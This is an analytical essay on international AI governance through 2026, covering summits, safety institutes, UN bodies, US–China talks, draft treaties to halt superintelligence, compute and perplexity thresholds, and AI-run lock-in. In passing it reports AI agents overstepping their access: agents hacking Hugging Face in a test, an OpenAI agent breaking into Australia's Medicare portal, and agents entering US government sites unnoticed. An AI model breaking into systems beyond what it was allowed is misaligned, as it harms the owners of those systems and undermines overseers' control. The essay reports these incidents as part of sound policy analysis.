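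| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | To make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | To cooperate voluntarily on access to AI, skills and economic benefits |

The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It committed states to very little, but the American and Chinese governments both endorsed its description of the danger.

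The Seoul summit came closest to producing a rule. Ministers said they would work out the level of capability at which a model would pose a severe risk, with proposals to follow in Paris. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish their own risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Shared thresholds would have been the kind of focal rule that cooperation in repeated games depends on. But neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi one contained any, and some of the companies missed the deadline for publishing their own.

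By the Paris summit, the hosts had dropped "safety" from the title. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, warned there that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the United States refused to sign the declaration. Britain also refused, but it objected that the text offered too little on national security and too little practical clarity on global governance. In New Delhi the United States signed a non-binding declaration, while the head of its delegation said the country totally rejected global governance of AI.

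The number of signatories roughly tripled as the promises became vaguer. This partly reflects the hosts' priorities, since France wanted investment and India wanted access for poorer countries. The summit series also has no secretariat, so nobody is responsible for following up on promises from one summit to the next, and each host can choose a different subject. The main part of Bletchley's work that continues is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which has a small permanent team. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

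### The safety institutes and their network

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, so that governments would have staff who could test models themselves. In November 2024 the two countries formed an international network with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Members have since run joint tests of models in several languages and compared their methods.

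All three names then changed within ten months. In February 2025 Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute, which would focus on threats such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons and would not work on bias or free speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept its voluntary tests for national-security risks, but its new tasks included assessing rival countries' AI and resisting foreign regulation of American companies. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

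The narrower mandates may even help, since an AI treaty would mainly be about cyber-attacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The changes are more worrying as a sign of how easily governments can alter the institutes. Neither government had created its institute by statute, so a minister could give it a new purpose with a press release. The institutes also need companies' consent to test models before release. Their funding comes from national budgets and varies widely. Britain started with £100 million, while Congress gave the American institute about $10 million for its first year.

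### The UN's panel and dialogue

The two UN bodies have a firmer legal basis. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a report by an advisory group that Secretary-General António Guterres had convened. In September 2024, member states promised to create both bodies, and the General Assembly did so by consensus in August 2025.

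The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, although two Americans are on the panel. Its job is to summarise the evidence each year without recommending particular policies. It cannot demand information from companies or inspect anything, and military AI is outside its remit. The founding resolution gave it no budget of its own, so it relies on help from a UN Secretariat that is short of money.

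The panel has still worked quickly, publishing a preliminary report in July 2026, five months after its appointment, and shorter briefs since. In September it warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). A November brief covered countries' ability to test AI in their own languages, in which models can be less safe.

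The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting, open to every UN member state, that ends in a summary rather than a negotiated text. At the first one, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). UN Secretary-General Guterres announced a pledge on child safety, a fund for AI and other initiatives at the meeting. These were his proposals and placed no obligations on states.

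### From New York to Bridgetown

AI dominated the opening of the General Assembly in September 2026. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about it that week, compared with three in 2017. Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in a farewell address. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the Security Council they wanted common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

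The most ambitious text of the week came from Norway and Finland. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. That is much closer to an institution capable of containing a danger than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. But the request is only to explore the idea, and signing commits a government to no specific action. Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission launched the call, but the United States, China and Britain were not on the launch list. By 20 November, 32 states supported it.

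On 9 November a meeting in Paris, separate from the 2025 summit, produced a second text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as its first signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten AI companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to independent third-party evaluation. President Macron said two weeks later that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

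Macron also argued that companies should have to accept these principles before they could sell in signatories' markets. This is the most promising idea in either text, because trade rules did a lot to keep countries in the Montreal Protocol. Such rules would work less well for AI. A company that wants European customers might submit the models it sells to them, but it could keep a more capable one for its own research or its government, and outsiders could not use market access to control that model.

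The Bridgetown summit of 23 November, which the UN and Barbados co-hosted, had a more modest purpose. Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", with common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries that lack the means to apply them. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted states to develop it within a year.

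States have not adopted such a framework or agreed to negotiate one. The summit's organisers had planned no negotiated outcome and left military AI off the agenda. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, had said beforehand that countries could use the proposal to build their own safety systems, but that it was "not a treaty, it's not regulation". The summit's Call to Action is mostly an appeal to governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries.

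That investment matters to safety. Gill pointed out that high-income countries have 500 computer incident response teams and low-income countries have six. But the investment would not slow a race between leading developers. Another difficulty is that Guterres leaves office at the end of December. His successor will inherit a deadline of November 2027 and may not share his enthusiasm for it.

### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

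The United States prefers to deal with its own companies. On 29 September about 20 executives and investors attended a lunch at the White House, where Trump and the companies' leaders signed a "morally binding" commitment. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, it encourages companies to set up internal controls during training, to give a team the job of preventing unintended intrusions, and to hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to a committee, which Mark Zuckerberg explained would be each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports. The Speaker of the House of Representatives spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement, but did not say what they would be.

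Görgen criticizes the companies severely, and incidents in the same account lend weight to the criticism. An OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. In another case, OpenAI did not notice that its agents had got into American government websites until an independent laboratory found out. A self-reporting system has to wait for companies to notice an incident and choose to report it, which took about three months for the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning their own standards body, to launch by early 2027, and companies have proposed limits on how capable their models may become.

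Trump still opposed international AI rules in November. At talks in Shenzhen on the 19th, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

China has been much more supportive of global governance. It signed the summit declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it wants to host in Shanghai. Nobody has yet asked China to let foreign inspectors into a computing centre, so it is uncertain how much this reveals about what it would accept. Supporting UN-led rules also carries little risk for China while the United States blocks them, and it appeals to countries that feel left out.

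The EU is the only one of these powers with a binding law that was written specifically for frontier models and applies across many countries. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, and requires the developer to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine companies that don't comply. The Act also applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, but it exempts military systems, and the EU cannot order a foreign laboratory to stop training.

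Britain started the summits and has one of the strongest testing institutes, yet it joined the United States in refusing to sign in Paris in 2025, and it was not among the first signatories of either call in 2026. Smaller states have moved the other way. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants buyers to have a "kill switch" so that a government could cut off access to a foreign company's models in an emergency. That would protect Barbados from a faulty product, but it offers less protection against a system that attacks from abroad.

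The G20 has contributed little so far. Its 2019 AI principles and its 2025 AI for Africa initiative are both voluntary, and the initiative came out of a summit that the United States boycotted. The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and will host the leaders in Miami in mid-December.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round followed before the change of president. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue had lapsed for about two years when AI came up again during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, but the two sides signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

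Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 revived it. The two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives substantially the same account as the White House, which makes that account somewhat more credible, since the two sides often describe their summits differently. The next round was to take place in November.

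If an AI system from one country accidentally attacked a power grid in the other, a quick explanation through an incident channel might prevent retaliation. But nobody has made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). As of 17 November, the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, and the November talks were still due (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). The Medicare case suggests another problem, since a government can't warn a rival about an incident that its own company has not reported.

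After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced a further understanding that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes beyond the 2024 nuclear statement, but neither government has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). "Major" and "involved" are both vague, and an outsider cannot tell whether an officer weighed a decision or simply approved a machine's recommendation.

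Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the agreement, and it may not, because both governments have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons. For the same reason, the agreement shows only that the two countries can find some shared goals while they compete. They have not agreed to slow the race, and in the same week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres.

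### The bodies on four counts

| Body | Binding duties | Verification | Secure funding | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | None | None | No; each host pays | Both attend; the United States refused to sign in Paris |
| Network of institutes | None | Tests, mostly with companies' consent | No; national budgets | The United States was a founder; China was not |
| UN scientific panel | None | None; it reviews evidence | No; existing UN resources | Experts from both, though the United States voted against the appointments |
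| UN dialogue | None | None | No; existing UN resources | Open to both |
| US–China dialogue and channel | None announced | None announced | Not stated | Both, and nobody else |
| Norway–Finland call and Paris Call | None | Proposed, with no inspectors yet | None | Neither government among the first signatories |

The last column matters most. Guterres said at Bridgetown that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a few companies. The arrangements with the most detailed evaluation plans did not begin with those two countries, and the arrangement that includes only those two has published almost no plans. Merging the arrangements would be an obvious improvement in theory, but the United States has spent 2026 opposing the kind of body that could merge them.

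### Early erosion, or a young regime growing

The summits are the best evidence of erosion. Governments promised risk thresholds in 2024, did not produce them, and by 2026 were signing declarations on other subjects. The United States went from founding the network of institutes to voting against the appointment of the UN panel's members in about 15 months. These are early signs of what Gray calls a "zombie", an organization that keeps operating without making progress toward its goals.

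People who expect the regime to grow can point to treaties that began with little. In 1985 the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer committed states mainly to research and cooperation, and the first limits on CFCs followed two years later. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it. At the same pace, the institution in the Norway–Finland call could be working by mid-2030. The demands of 2026 are also stronger than those of 2023, partly because governments now have real incidents to react to.

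The climate regime is a less comforting precedent. Governments founded a scientific panel in 1988 and signed a treaty in 1992 that nearly every country joined. By most measures the regime grew very well, but emissions continued to rise for decades, and the United States is now leaving both the panel and the treaty.

Both readings are partly right, since they describe different bodies. The summit series has eroded, while the UN bodies, the calls by smaller states and the US–China talks are growing from a very low base. But the ozone and atomic energy precedents depended on the main CFC producers and both nuclear superpowers taking part in the negotiations. AI cooperation lacks comparable participation, since the most ambitious proposals have come from countries that would mostly be asking others to stop. These countries' support could still help by settling what a good agreement would contain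 before the United States or China is ready to consider one.

Almost everything on the list also depends on particular people. The US–China channel came from summits between two leaders, the risk-management framework from a departing Secretary-General, and the company commitments from a president whose term ends in January 2029. A treaty organisation has staff who stay when politicians leave office, but these bodies, apart from the national institutes, have very few such staff. The case for early erosion will be much stronger if the November 2027 deadline passes without a text, or if there is still nobody to answer the incident channel by then.

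## Proposed treaties to limit advanced AI, and how they would stay in force

Researchers and campaigners have published several draft treaties on frontier AI since 2023. Governments could start from these drafts, but none has adopted one. Any such treaty would have to work for a technology that changes much faster than nuclear reactors or refrigerants do.

### A halt led by the United States and China

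The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Each member would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. Members would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop such work elsewhere.

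Nobody can tell in advance which system will be superintelligent, so the draft relies on compute thresholds, which are legal limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve and monitor it, and it may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
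| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Forbidden |

These limits are low. About 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one at that scale.

Inspectors would check compliance mainly by tracking AI chips. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move them to a monitored site. A new Coalition Technical Body would track chips from the factory onwards and check what they were used for.

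The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues want it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades, which makes it a transitional institution. They suggest four conditions for lifting it:

- a field of alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend) with a record of success going back years
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence
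- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored project that would develop AI with due caution

If states had a 50 per cent chance of meeting each condition within 20 years, and the chances were independent, they would have only a 6 per cent chance of meeting all four. Meeting one would probably make the others easier, so the real odds should be better. But governments might also add conditions, such as an answer to mass unemployment.

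The Technical Body could revise the thresholds, and its director could make emergency changes lasting up to 30 days. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could veto these decisions. Amendments would need the Council's unanimous consent, and the parties would hold a review every three years. The draft therefore lets experts update the limits without a new treaty, much as the Montreal Protocol does, but either the United States or China could block the updates.

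The Council would also have to agree on any challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The United States or China could therefore apparently refuse to be inspected, a power similar to the veto that Baruch tried to remove in 1946. The draft addresses this by having both countries gather their own intelligence, so that neither needs the Council's permission to find out about a violation. That seems realistic, since no vote could force either country to comply.

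A member could leave on 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to cooperate while the coalition ensured it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. This is much better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires only three months' notice and lets a departing state keep everything it has built. The rule might work well against a small country that buys all its chips abroad. But the United States would be very unlikely to hand over its data centres when leaving, and nobody could force it to.

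The parties to the ABM and INF treaties withdrew about once in every 60 country-years. At that rate, an AI treaty that either of two rival powers could end by withdrawing would have about a 51 per cent chance of lasting 20 years and a 19 per cent chance of lasting 50. Two withdrawals are slim evidence, but these treaties are the closest precedent for one that depends on two rivals.

Lifting the halt would presumably require the consent of both the United States and China, but either country could leave the treaty just by giving notice. The treaty could therefore be most fragile when its work seems nearly done. If the United States decided that researchers had solved alignment and China disagreed, the United States would have a strong reason to withdraw.

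### ControlAI's campaign, and an agency like the IAEA

The campaign group ControlAI wants a similar ban. Its founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, co-wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its main provision is a worldwide ban on developing AI with more than an agreed amount of computing power. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and others published in 2024, aims first to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then to build an international system that does not collapse over time, and only after that to develop transformative AI under human control. By the estimate above, a treaty between two rivals has about an even chance of lasting 20 years.

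In a June essay in the magazine Persuasion, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That is true of a government that is sure of the danger, but a less certain government might gain by cheating on a treaty. For example, it might value a lasting lead in AI at 20, a treaty that holds at 3, and human extinction at −100. If it expects the others to comply, it gains by cheating unless it puts the chance of extinction above about 14 per cent. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance at around 10 per cent. These values are invented, and the result depends heavily on them: a government that valued extinction at −1,000 would comply at any chance above 2 per cent. The result also depends on each new government's own estimate of the risk, which might well be lower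 after 30 quiet years under a treaty.

In Canada, ControlAI is asking the government to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. Conservative and Bloc Québécois members of parliament support the campaign, as do several senators and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Canada cannot stop the race to build superintelligence by itself, but support from several political parties would help a treaty last. The next government can easily leave a treaty that only one party supports, as happened with American membership of the World Health Organization.

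Other proposals start with an inspectorate. In 2023, Guterres and the leaders of OpenAI backed an AI body like the IAEA. In *Governance of superintelligence*, published that May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority for any project above some threshold of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, restrict how companies deploy them and require audits. They did not specify the threshold, how long the authority would last or how a state could leave it.

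An inspectorate can be separate from a ban. The IAEA opened 13 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and Scher and colleagues likewise expect several agreements to cover the different parts of their draft. If states abandoned a ban, a separate inspectorate would still have its staff, records and methods, so a new ban could begin sooner. The drawback is that states could abandon the ban and keep the inspectorate for appearances, in which case inspectors could report on an AI race but would have no power to stop it.

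### Why a compute threshold loses its effect

A limit of 10²⁴ operations on training would allow more capable AI over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. The Montreal Protocol's limits do not weaken in this way, since a tonne of CFC-11 does as much damage to the ozone layer now as it did in 1987.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the factor at about six. If efficiency improves by a factor of k each year, a capability that needs C operations today will need C/kᵗ after t years. The table applies this formula to a capability that needs 10²⁴ operations today. The last column gives the time until a developer could reach it with 10²² operations, the threshold below which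 the MIRI draft requires no monitoring.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after five years | Years until unmonitored training is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 |
| 3 times | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 4.2 |
| 1.5 times | 1.3 × 10²³ | 11 |
| 1.1 times | 6.2 × 10²³ | 48 |

The gap between the two thresholds would last a century only if efficiency improved by less than 5 per cent a year. At recent rates, it would close before the treaty's second review conference.

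The number of people to watch grows just as fast. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need about four years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, so their owners are little concern at first. After five years of sixfold annual gains, the same chips could produce the same capability in under five hours. To keep up with those gains, the treaty would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to one in about a year and a half. An H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit would fall to their level within three years, or up to four and a half if the annual gains were threefold. A treaty that began by covering a few dozen companies would then need to cover a large part of the world's households.

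Institutions seldom move this quickly. After inspectors found Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA's members took six years to agree on the main reform in response. If the number of operations needed for a given AI capability fell sixfold each year, it would fall by a factor of more than 46,000 over the same period.

Projecting these rates very far ahead is unreliable. After ten years at the higher rate, 16 chips could match in one second a training run that takes them years today, which is hard to believe. The gains also come from a period when companies spent more on large experiments every year, and a treaty that stopped those experiments would probably slow the gains. A low threshold also adds some delay. If a dangerous system needed 10²⁷ operations today, it would take nearly four years of sixfold gains, or more than six of threefold gains, before anyone could build one within the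 limit of 10²⁴.

But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed about sevenfold in one step. A steady decline would give inspectors plenty of warning that the treaty was becoming unstable, but a jump might give them very little. A different approach to AI that needed far less computing power could make the thresholds irrelevant.

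Evidence from inside Anthropic supports the worry. Kaplan (2026), its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had generally guessed higher, which suggests that governments could not rely on public estimates to enforce a compute threshold.

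### What could slow the erosion

The obvious solution is to lower the thresholds as efficiency improves, and the MIRI draft allows the Technical Body to do this. But if the two Council members fail to agree, the old limit stays in place while the technology advances. If each member would accept a necessary cut nine times out of ten, independently of the other, the chance of getting ten yearly cuts in a row is only about 12 per cent. Negotiators could instead write the cuts into the treaty and require both members to agree before cancelling one. If each member independently wanted to cancel in one year out of ten, all ten cuts would go ahead about 90 per cent of the time. An automatic schedule could run too fast or too slow, and states might refuse to sign one, but it would still be among the easiest improvements to make to these drafts.

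Lowering the limits over time works only until they cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

Controlling chip production would keep the limits in force for longer. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Inspectors could monitor so few factories fairly easily. Production is this concentrated in the 2020s, but it may not stay so, because any country that expected the treaty to last would have a reason to develop its own supply, if only as insurance.

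Scher and colleagues also considered closing the chip factories and destroying existing chips. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to replace them, whereas with today's factories and chips it could move quickly. They chose the milder version because it keeps today's AI in use and seems easier to get countries to accept, but it makes the treaty much less durable. In the earlier model of lapses and rebuilding, with one failure a century and five years to rebuild, the expected time to catastrophe is 121 years if a lapse takes one year on average to turn deadly, and 310 years if it takes ten.

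Limits on research would slow the efficiency gains themselves. The draft would restrict work on more capable general-purpose AI, on training methods that need much less computing power, on more efficient AI chips, and on anything that undermines verification. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no way to avoid it. If the restrictions cut the yearly efficiency gain from sixfold to 1.5-fold, the gap between the thresholds would last 11 years instead of less than three.

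Scher and colleagues think limits on AI research are enforceable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because AI systems already do a growing share of the leading companies' research, and interviews with human researchers would miss some of it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. The draft treaty was meant to take effect before AI development reached this point. Scher and colleagues warn that once somebody has trained AI that can automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would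 be more invasive.

AI might also help the inspectors by reading training code and chip records from thousands of sites, which could keep costs down as the number of sites grew. The draft already gives the Technical Body the job of developing better verification methods. But both sides would have to trust the AI, and each would insist on closely examining any model the other had built before accepting it. If the limits ever reached home computers, AI-assisted monitoring would begin to resemble Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon.

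### The limits that AI companies have proposed

Executives have recently proposed limiting what a model can do instead of how much computing goes into it. In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) proposes that companies use a shared measure of progress to set common limits, and promise not to cross a limit until they have reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

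The measure, perplexity, shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a very large body of data. A lower perplexity means better predictions. If the model gives the words that come next an average probability (a geometric mean) of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. They also argue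 that companies need shared rules so that cautious ones are not left behind.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It also sets no duration and no rule for leaving, so a company could presumably drop out whenever it liked. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the text so far, but it is too harsh on the principle, which would be a real constraint if anyone enforced it. Some companies missed the deadline for a similar promise they made in Seoul in 2024.

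More efficient training methods weaken a compute threshold because they let a developer build a more capable model with the same 10²⁴ operations. A cap on perplexity would still hold, because it limits how well a model can predict text, however efficiently it was trained. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

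It also becomes less effective over time because companies improve models after pretraining, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica reports capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from improvements the graph doesn't capture.

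Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as capability at the frontier of such models, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that holds generally, a cap would at best halve the speed of progress, and a danger five years away would arrive in about ten. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models. Under a cap, those companies would put more effort into the later stages of training, so the delay could easily be shorter.

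In his reply of 4 December, Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures. He argues that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last point is the most serious for safety because, as Lorica notes, reinforcement learning brings its own alignment problems, so a cap might slow AI down while making it somewhat harder to trust. Kaplan wants a complete system for pacing AI that makes up for these weaknesses, and says that AI must not improve itself without human oversight.

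The best assessment is probably *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* by Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026). They favour the cap as it stands, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, but they think a durable slowdown will need other limits too. Auditors would have to examine companies' data and training methods to verify the scores. Their larger worry is overhang, the build-up of better algorithms that companies keep discovering but the cap forbids them to use. A company that broke the standard, or a thief who stole the discoveries, could then catch up very quickly. After five years of sixfold annual gains, the unused improvements would multiply to a factor of nearly 8,000. A cap without limits on research would therefore become more dangerous to abandon the longer it lasted. Larsen and colleagues argue that the time gained may still justify this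 risk, and that governments might never lift the limits all at once.

### Objections and the proposers' replies

Scher and colleagues argue, against sceptics, that a treaty on AI could be verified because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. This is convincing for large computing centres if inspectors can visit them, since methods for checking chips remotely are still at an early stage. It is much less convincing for research. The thresholds can last only if the treaty's restrictions on research work, and these are the hardest part to check because research is often just people and computers working on ideas.

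Even a small gap in verification might make cheating worthwhile. Under the payoffs used earlier, if success brought a permanent lead, a state would do better by complying only if at least about nine in ten attempts to cheat failed. The MIRI draft tries to raise the failure rate with sanctions and, as a last resort, narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks on sites where someone is building superintelligence. That threat might deter a small country, but against a nuclear power it would either lack credibility or risk nuclear war.

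Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a treaty could collapse over a suspicion, even if nobody had cheated. Leaders who suspect a secret project abroad may weigh that threat against the risk of tearing up the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that racing is worse, and that partial restraint gains little time. An American pause might last six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps two years before somebody else did.

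A halt would also delay benefits. OpenAI's essay gives faster scientific discovery and new treatments for disease as reasons to keep building. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up valuable capabilities, but note that people could keep using existing models and developing narrow ones for medicine or driving. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. For anyone who shares that estimate, this is a strong argument for a pause of some length. But a pause would get harder to sustain politically as the years pass, because patients would know which cures they were waiting for, and voters who never saw the catastrophe that the treaty prevented might come to doubt that it was ever likely.

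Finally, the draft would give a few officials a lot of power. They would supervise the world's AI chips and track researchers, and two governments would make the main decisions. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence and kept control of it could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. They suggest narrow mandates, multilateral control and openness as safeguards. The comparison is fair for the next decade or two, but less so for an institution that might run for a century, because its officials would have much longer to extend their powers.

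The two-member Council is also a problem for durability. The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, would start without a seat, as would every country that had to give up its own AI ambitions. The draft does allow the Council to grow, and starting with two members makes decisions quicker. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived resentment of a similar division, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. But most of that treaty's members never wanted nuclear weapons, whereas nearly every country wants better AI.

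## Institutions run by AI systems that might last for millions of years

Every treaty and organisation described so far depends on people, who grow old, change their minds and lose elections. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that an institution in which AI does all the essential work could pursue its founders' goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. This is the strongest argument that cooperation could last indefinitely.

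Lock-in means that some important feature of the future has become very unlikely to change for a very long time. Finnveden and colleagues think that AGI would make extreme forms of it possible. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, so they do not need to assume superintelligence. They make three claims:

1. People could store detailed goals far into the future without losing any information.
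2. With enough investment, people could build an AI-run institution that faithfully pursued those goals until something outside stopped it, or until the goals themselves required it to stop.
3. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the power to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years.

One of their example goals is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is close to what a permanent AI treaty would need. They argue that all this is feasible but say much less about how likely anyone is to do it.

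### Storing a goal without losing any of it

A written treaty records only a little of what its negotiators meant. As Finnveden and colleagues point out, we can no longer find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies have created. An AI could preserve far more by discussing borderline cases at length with an institution's founders, and officials could still consult it centuries later. If scientists learn to copy a human brain into a computer, the founders themselves could remain available for questions.

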